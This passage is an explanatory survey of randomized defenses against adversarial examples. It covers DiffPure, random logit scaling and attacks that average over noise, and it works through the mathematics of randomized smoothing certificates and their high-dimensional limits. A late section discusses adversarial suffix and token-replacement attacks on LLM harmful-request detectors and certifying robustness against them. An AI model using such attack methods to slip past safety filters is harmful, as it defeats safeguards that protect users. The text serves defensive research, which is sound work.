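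The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into pictures. It kept 67% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when alternating between two. Three patterns worked as well as full randomness, which gave 88%.

Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from removing the noise. That may be right, but accuracy fell from 88% to 67% when the randomness was fixed, which is too large a drop to support their broader claim that fixing it doesn't reduce robustness. The randomness may offer real protection or only make the attack less effective. Later attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy, so at least part of the 88% reflects a weak attack. The paper also doesn't state the perturbation budget for this comparison, so the percentages don't establish robustness on any particular perturbation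 set.

If randomness is supposed to explain a defense's robustness, Carlini and colleagues recommend checking the evaluation by attacking the defense with one fixed draw. If the attack still fails, something is probably wrong with the attack. If it succeeds, the evaluator can restore the randomness little by little and see whether the success rate falls.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) proves that a deterministic majority vote over enough fixed random draws performs about as well under attack as the original randomized defense. The number of draws needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of perturbed images the attacker can choose from. In an 8-bit CIFAR-10 image, a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each of the 3,072 color values, or up to 17^3,072 images. The natural logarithm of that number is only about 8,700.

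### The case for choosing at random

The example with A and B also shows how randomness can help. If the defender always uses A and the attacker knows it, the attacker always succeeds. If the defender picks A with probability w and B otherwise, the attacker's best chance is the larger of w and 1 − w, which is lowest when w is 1/2. An even random choice halves the attacker's chance if he can't see the draw and has only one attempt.

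*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) treats attack and defense as a game and proves that a randomized classifier can outperform any deterministic one. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) specifies that this result concerns "regularized" adversaries, who are penalized for the changes they make. As a practical method, the 2020 paper proposes training a second classifier to resist the attacks that work on the first, then choosing between the two at random. The second classifier has weak points of its own, so more changes can cause an error. The defender has to set the probability of choosing each classifier so that the most damaging changes rarely succeed.

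*Mixed Nash Equilibria* studies the game in which the attacker may also randomize. It proves that the best achievable result is the same whichever side announces its probabilities first. With A and B, that result is 1/2. A defender who uses the best distribution therefore loses nothing by publishing it, which agrees with the advice to keep only the draws secret.

*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that when a defense chooses among several classifiers at random, its error rate under attack can't exceed that of the worst classifier in the group. Averaging the classifiers' outputs gives no such guarantee, and the paper constructs two classifiers whose average is easier to attack than either one alone.

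The practical benefit of a random choice is harder to establish, because attacks that average gradients can fail badly on such groups. Suppose a step in some direction raises A's loss by exactly as much as it lowers B's. The average gradient is then zero, so EOT doesn't move and finds no error. Yet a step in either direction might fool one of the two classifiers and succeed half the time.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) argues that the standard adaptive attack, which uses gradients averaged over the classifiers, overestimates the robustness of these defenses. The paper proposes an attack that adjusts the perturbation to fool each classifier in turn and keeps an adjustment only if the average accuracy doesn't rise. A mixture that looks more robust than a single classifier under the standard attack may lose some or all of that advantage under this one.

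### Random scores and a limit on queries

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) uses randomness against attackers who can only query a model. Many of these attackers make a small change to an image and keep it if the model's score for the correct class falls. The defense multiplies all of the model's scores by a random positive number m before returning them. The order of the classes stays the same, so the model gives the same label, but the attacker can no longer tell whether a score fell because of his change or because of m.

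Their threat model gives the attacker 10,000 queries and an L-infinity budget of 0.05. He knows how the defense works but not the value of m. On a CIFAR-10 network without the defense, a strong attack named Square succeeded on every image. With the defense, it succeeded on 59.9% of images when m was between 0.5 and 10, and on 43.1% when m was between 0.5 and 1,000.

Dashtbani and colleagues also tested an attacker who repeats each query and averages the scores, as in EOT. With ten queries per step, his success rate rose from 40.5% to 55.5% for the narrower range of m and from 36.3% to 42.5% for the wider one. Against three other randomized defenses, the same attack succeeded on 70% to 83% of the images.

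Averaging may not be the best attack here. If the scores for three classes are 4, 2 and 1, the top score leads the others by 2 and 3. Multiplying the scores by m = 10 turns these gaps into 20 and 30, but their ratio is still 2/3. An attacker who sees at least three scores can therefore compare these ratios, which don't depend on m, and may not need to repeat any queries.

Since the defense never changes a label, the protected model misclassifies exactly the same images as the unprotected one. P_hidden and P_seen are equal, and both are 1 for every image with an adversarial example in S(x). The defense only makes such examples harder to find for an attacker who relies on scores. Dashtbani and colleagues acknowledge that it does little against attackers who use only the labels, but note that such attacks need many more queries. The claim therefore depends on the query limit and on what the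 model reveals, and it does not cover white-box robustness.

### What the threat model must state

If the checklist item refers to a defense's own randomness, "the perturbation space" has to include more than S(x). For a claim that others can test, the threat model should state:

- **The inputs.** Which changes S(x) allows, and whether the attacker can submit different members of S(x) in successive attempts.
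- **The draws.** Whether the attacker sees the random values before he chooses his input. He should always know their distribution.
- **How long a draw lasts.** Whether the defense draws new values for every query, for every user or only once.
- **The answer.** How many draws the defense combines into one answer, and whether the attacker sees only the label or also the scores.
- **The attempts.** How many queries the attacker can make while he prepares the attack, and how many times he can submit the result.
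- **Success.** Whether one error is enough, or whether the attacker needs an error on most or all draws.

A complete claim might be that, for 60% of test images, an attacker has at most a 10% chance of causing an error in five attempts, given that he has an L-infinity budget of 8/255, knows the distribution but not the draws, and faces new draws on each attempt. For each of those images, every allowed change must cause an error on at most about 2.1% of draws, because 1 − (1 − 0.021)⁵ is about 10%.

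## Randomized smoothing: how the noise determines the certified set

Randomized smoothing is a randomized defense that takes a vote over many noisy copies of an input, and its robustness can be proved. If one answer wins the vote by a wide margin, it also wins for every input close enough to the original. The noise determines the required distance and the norm used to measure it.

### From noisy copies to a radius

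Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier f, the base classifier, and Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give a noisy copy:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_c\;P\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big]$$

To certify an image, their program takes five steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common class, A.
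2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how often f returns A. (Reusing the first 100 would favor a class that had merely been lucky.)
3. Compute from this count a lower bound p_A on the probability that f returns A for a noisy copy. The bound may be too high in at most 0.1% of cases.
4. Take p_B = 1 − p_A as an upper bound on the probability of any other class.
5. If p_A is above 1/2, report class A and the radius R. Otherwise abstain.

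The radius is

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The smoothed classifier returns A for every input whose L2 distance from x is less than R.

For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is about −2.33, so R is about 1.16, more than twice the usual L2 budget of 0.5. To get an L-infinity guarantee, we have to divide R by √3072, which gives about 5.35/255, less than the usual 8/255. To reach 8/255 with the same noise, f would have to return A for about 99.975% of the noisy copies.

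The noise is much larger than the changes it protects against. In this example its typical L2 norm is about 28, or 24 times R. An ordinary network does badly on images with this much noise, so Cohen and colleagues train f on images with the same kind of noise added. The formula assumes nothing about f, so smoothing works with large networks. In 2019 it was the only certified defense known to work on full-size ImageNet images.

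### Why the vote can't change inside the radius

Suppose the attacker adds a change δ to x. We know only that f returns A for at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. In the proof, we look for the classifier that satisfies this condition and returns A least often for noisy copies of x + δ.

The noisy copies of x and of x + δ form two clouds with the same shape, one displaced by δ. At any point z, the ratio of their densities is

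$$\frac{\text{density around }x+\delta}{\text{density around }x}=\exp\!\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier returns A on the points where the ratio is smallest, up to a share p_A of the first cloud. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, no other choice is worse. The points where it returns A lie on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, so the worst classifier is linear.

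The boundary is at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The attacker's change moves the center of the cloud toward it by the L2 norm of δ, so A's share can't fall below

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

By the same argument, no other class's share can rise above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ). A stays ahead as long as the lower bound on its share exceeds this upper bound, and solving that inequality for ‖δ‖₂ gives R. In the example, a change of size 1.0 can lower A's share from 99% to 63% at worst, and a change of size 1.16 could tie the vote.

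Cohen and colleagues also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from these two probabilities alone. For every perturbation longer than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose vote changes. The set that Gaussian noise certifies is therefore exactly an L2 ball. A particular network may withstand larger perturbations, but proving it requires more information about the network.

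### The ideal vote and a finite sample

The theorem is about g, the result of a vote over infinitely many noisy copies of the input. That result is deterministic, so it doesn't matter whether the attacker sees the noise draws. But a computer can only estimate g from a finite number of copies, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in that estimate.

Certificates themselves can be wrong. If each has a 0.1% chance of overstating the radius, up to ten of 10,000 may do so on average. A small sample also limits the radius, even if f returns A for every copy. With n unanimous copies, the lower bound on the probability of A is only 0.001^(1/n):

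| Unanimous copies | Lower bound p_A | Largest radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 1.50σ | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.93% | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.993% | 3.81σ | 1.91 |

Certifying a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million noisy copies. In the CIFAR-10 example, 990 votes out of 1,000 certify a radius of about 0.99, and 99,000 out of 100,000 certify just under 1.15. If the true vote share were known to be exactly 99%, the radius would be 1.16.

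Classifying 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so a model in use has to use fewer copies. The prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstains unless one class clearly leads the vote among the copies, so the chance that it returns a different class from the smoothed classifier g is at most 0.1%. On unaltered ImageNet images, it abstained 12% of the time with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

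An attacker can make the model abstain much more often without leaving the certified ball. If a change of size 1.0 lowers A's share to 63%, a typical vote over 100 copies is 63 to 37, which is so close that the procedure abstains. A vote over 1,000 copies would nearly always produce an answer. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which A keeps a clear lead.

The 0.1% limit also assumes that the defense draws its noise independently of the input. An attacker who can predict the noise could tailor the perturbation to those 100 copies, and one who can try repeatedly gets another chance of an error with each attempt.

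### Certified accuracy on ImageNet

The table shows the share of 500 ImageNet test images that the smoothed classifiers of 2019 classified correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value. The second column is the L2 radius divided by √d (about 388 for these images).

| L2 radius | L-infinity radius it guarantees | σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
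| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.3/255 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 2.0/255 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise permits larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. The L-infinity radii in the first two rows are smaller than 1/255, the smallest possible change to a value in an 8-bit image, so they cover no image other than the original. Later researchers trained the base classifier on adversarial examples as well as noise, and according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), this led to larger L2 radii.

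### Cube-shaped noise for L1

A different noise distribution certifies a different set. Suppose the defense adds to every value a random number drawn uniformly between −λ and λ. The noisy copies of x then fill a cube with sides of length 2λ, and those of x + δ fill the same cube displaced by δ. The share of the first cube that lies outside the second is

$$1-\prod_i\Big(1-\frac{|\delta_i|}{2\lambda}\Big)\;\le\;\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{2\lambda}.$$

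In the worst case, f returns A everywhere in the part that the displacement removes and nowhere in the part that it adds. A's share then falls by at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ, so A keeps its majority if

$$\|\delta\|_1 < 2\lambda\Big(p_A-\tfrac12\Big).$$

The L1 norm appears because each coordinate of δ cuts a slice off the cube, and the slices roughly add up.

*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) derives the best noise for each norm. Among regions of a given volume, the noise should fill the one that keeps the most overlap with its original position when an allowed perturbation shifts it. This region is a Wulff crystal, a shape physicists have studied since 1901 because it minimizes a crystal's surface energy. It is a cube for L1 and a ball for L2. For L-infinity it is a complicated polytope, and in high dimensions it is closer to a ball than to a cube.

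Uniform noise is best for L1 perturbations when the correct class narrowly wins the vote. If p_A is 80%, uniform noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 certifies an L1 radius of 0.52, while Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation certifies 0.42. When p_A is above about 93%, Gaussian noise certifies the larger radius. At 99%, it certifies 1.16, compared with 0.85 for uniform noise.

On real images, uniform noise was still much better for L1 than the earlier choice, Laplace noise, which produces occasional large values. These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10:

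| L1 radius | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise | 61% | 39% | 16% | 3% |
| Uniform noise | 70% | 59% | 43% | 18% |
| Uniform noise, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 28% |

Stability training optimizes the network to give similar outputs on an image and its noisy copy. The largest radius here is only a third of the L1 bound of 12 that recent work on several norms uses for CIFAR-10.

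### Limits in high dimensions

No noise works nearly as well for L-infinity. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, prove that for p above 2, the largest L-p radius that smoothing can certify with independent noise on every value shrinks at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{d^{\,1/2-1/p}},$$

which for L-infinity is 1/√d. Their proof uses a base classifier that adds up all d values and compares the sum with a threshold. The noise in the sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, because independent errors partly cancel. An attacker who moves every value by ε moves the sum by εd, since his changes all point the same way. He therefore needs an ε of only about σ/√d to change the vote.

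For the CIFAR-10 example, their bound is about 16/255, only three times the radius that Gaussian noise certifies. No independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 can certify a larger radius from the same two probabilities. Uniform noise does far worse than Gaussian noise. Changing every value cuts a slice off the cube in each of the 3,072 dimensions, so the L-infinity radius stays below 2λ/d, or about 0.14/255.

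Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption of independence. They show that to guarantee a fixed L-infinity radius for every possible base classifier, the variance of the noise must grow in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixels. They conclude that certifying an L2 radius and dividing it by √d is almost the best that smoothing can do.

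With Gaussian noise and p_A at 99%, the usual L-infinity budgets need the following noise:

| Dataset | L-infinity budget | L2 radius needed | σ needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.75 |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 8.4 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet | 8/255 | 12.2 | 5.2 |

The range from black to white is 1, so noise of 3.6 leaves little of a digit visible, and f would probably not classify 99% of the noisy copies correctly.

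Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, so the ImageNet figure is less severe than it looks. Averaging each block of 7 by 7 pixels turns a 224-pixel image into a 32-pixel one and reduces σ from 5.2 to 0.75, the level that CIFAR-10 needs. Higher resolution therefore doesn't make a budget of 8/255 harder to certify, provided that the smaller image still shows what the object is. With ImageNet's thousand classes, that image may often be too coarse, and accuracy was already down to 44% at σ = 1.

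Yang and colleagues prove a similar limit even for noise whose distribution changes from input to input. The limit applies to methods that use only the class probabilities, so a method that measures more about the base classifier might avoid it. They mention one such algorithm, which is 100 times slower. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) instead smooths in a lower-dimensional space and uses the result to derive an L2 radius for the full image.

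### Choosing the noise to fit the attacker

The L2 ball in Cohen and colleagues' theorem follows from the Gaussian noise, not from an analysis of what attackers do. Blum and colleagues also attribute the focus on L2 to the noise, which has the same rotational symmetry as an L2 ball. Few attackers are limited to an L2 ball, so researchers probably certify L2 so often because they can prove guarantees for it. The proofs are still valid, but a paper that uses one to support a security claim has to justify the norm.

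A defender can also start from the threat and choose the noise to match. When every feature is expressed in dollars, the fraudster with $20 to spend on reviews, account age and photographs is limited to an L1 ball of radius $20. Uniform noise suits this ball, and the defender can add up to $25 of it in either direction to each feature, which is equivalent to 12.5 reviews, five months of account age or fifty photographs. If the detector flags an account as fake in at least 90% of the noisy copies, the certified radius is 2 × 25 × 0.4, or $20. Unlike the earlier calculation for a linear model, this works for any detector that stays accurate with this much noise.

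Gaussian noise is adjustable in a similar way. If feature i gets noise with its own standard deviation σᵢ, the certified set is an ellipsoid, longer in the directions with more noise:

$$\sum_i\Big(\frac{\delta_i}{\sigma_i}\Big)^2<\Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2$$

A feature that the attacker can't change needs no noise. Li (2026) applies this in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* to language models that read descriptions of network connections and flag attacks. The attacker controls his packet sizes and port numbers but not how the server responds. Li therefore adds noise only to the features that the attacker can set directly, which number 14, 25 and 27 in the three datasets.

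On one dataset, this lowered the abstention rate to 8%, from 68% with noise on all features, but much of the improvement came from training the model on the same kind of noise. Against a baseline with matching training, certified accuracy on that dataset was 4 to 19 points higher.

Li limits the attacker in the L-infinity norm but certifies an L2 radius, and warns readers not to treat the result as a full L-infinity certificate. How much the difference matters depends on the budget. An L2 ball contains the whole L-infinity ball if its radius is at least √n times the budget, where n is the number of features the attacker controls:

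| L-infinity budget | L2 radius needed, 14 features | L2 radius needed, 25 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | 1.12 | 1.50 |

On these two datasets, 55% to 100% of the test inputs are classified correctly and have a certified L2 radius large enough to cover every change within an L-infinity budget of 0.05. Converting the L2 radius to an L-infinity radius divides it by only 4 or 5, compared with 55 on CIFAR-10, because the attacker controls so few features.

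The median radii, between 0.45 and 0.96, are too small for a budget of 0.30, partly because of the sample size. Language models are slow, so Li classifies only 200 noisy copies of each input. This limits the radius to about 1.83σ. When σ = 0.25, the limit is 0.46, which is too small for a budget of 0.15 even if all the copies agree.

The choice of features reflects what an attacker can do, but the budget doesn't. Several features are packet header flags with a value of 0 or 1. An attacker can set these freely, but even the largest budget, 0.30, is too small to flip one. Changing the size of packets may also change features such as the average data rate, which the certificate treats as fixed.

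### Rotations

The theorem holds for any function f, so a defense can add noise to an image's angle instead of its pixels. Suppose it rotates an image by many random angles with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and f returns A for at least 99% of them. The formula gives a radius of 23 degrees, so A would win the vote for any rotation of up to 23 degrees in either direction. An angle is a single number, so the radius is the same in every L-p norm and doesn't shrink with dimension.

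This calculation assumes that rotating an image by 5 degrees and then by 7 is the same as rotating it once by 12. For digital images that is only roughly true, because each rotation estimates new pixel values from neighboring pixels and may cut off the corners. A valid certificate must also bound how much these differences can change the vote.

### Changes to words

For text, a natural measure of change is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the attacker replaces, which is an L0 size. Hiding tokens at random certifies a set defined by a limit on this number.

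Suppose a defense hides each token of a request with probability 90% before a detector classifies the request as harmful or harmless. If the attacker has replaced k tokens, the defense hides all of them with probability 0.9ᵏ, and the detector then receives the same input as it would have without the attack. The share of "harmful" verdicts can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If that share starts at 99% and has to stay above 50%, the certificate covers up to six replaced tokens. If the defense hides only half of the tokens, the certificate doesn't cover even one. To certify six replaced tokens, the detector therefore has to recognize a harmful request from about a tenth of its text.

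*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* computes such certificates for two kinds of noise, hiding tokens and replacing them with random ones. It lists the possible noisy texts and finds the worst detector consistent with the measured share of "harmful" verdicts. This is the Neyman–Pearson argument again, solved as a knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited size with the most valuable items. If the detector always answers yes or no, the worst detector can't split an item, which can make the certificate stronger.

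On 50 harmful requests, the paper's attack left four deterministic defenses with 0% to 2% robustness and three randomized ones with 62% to 88%, though the latter figures are only loose upper bounds. With random replacement, the average certified radius is 2.02 tokens for a detector based on GPT-4o if the attacker can replace tokens anywhere, and 6.41 tokens for one based on Llama-3-8B if the attacker can only change a suffix. Both averages are far below the 20-token suffix that the attack used, so the randomized defenses' true robustness at that budget remains largely unknown.

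A larger certified radius would not necessarily be better here, since a suffix of that length can change what a request means. The paper's example is a suffix that asks the model to refuse and explain the danger. Replacing a single token in the middle of a request can also change its meaning, as when "build a bomb" becomes "report a bomb". Human readers therefore need to check an L0 budget for text, just as they need to check an L-p budget for images.

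### Smoothing without a certificate

*Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) uses smoothing without computing a certificate. The models it tests use another vehicle's recent path to predict where that vehicle will drive, so that a self-driving car can plan ahead. The attacker drives the other vehicle and changes its path by up to a meter, keeping to paths a real car could follow. The defense averages the predictions from 20 noisy copies of the observed path.

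The researchers tried adding noise to the vehicle's positions and, separately, to its control inputs, such as acceleration. With control noise, the altered paths remain physically possible. The table shows the average distance between predicted and actual positions for two models at German roundabouts, using control noise at the lowest of three strengths. The researchers also trained the first model with this noise but added it to the second only during testing.

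| Model | No attack | Attack up to 0.25 m | Attack up to 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.12 m | 4.99 m | 6.34 m |
| Trajectron++, smoothed | 0.38 m | 0.49 m | 1.10 m |
| ADAPT | 0.54 m | 0.66 m | 0.75 m |
| ADAPT, smoothed | 0.49 m | 0.54 m | 0.57 m |

Smoothing reduced Trajectron++'s error under the smaller attack by a factor of ten. Without an attack, however, it tripled the error, and even the best of the 12 smoothed versions had 2.6 times the original error. The abstract claims that smoothing doesn't compromise accuracy in ordinary conditions, which is true for ADAPT but not for Trajectron++.

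The attacks follow the gradient of the prediction error, but the paper doesn't specify whether that gradient was computed on the smoothed model or the original one. If it was the original, an attacker who averages over the noise might do considerably more damage. Smoothed predictors of this kind can also be certified with a region that contains the prediction with high probability after any sufficiently small attack. Schumann and colleagues leave it to future work whether such regions would be small enough to help a car plan its route.
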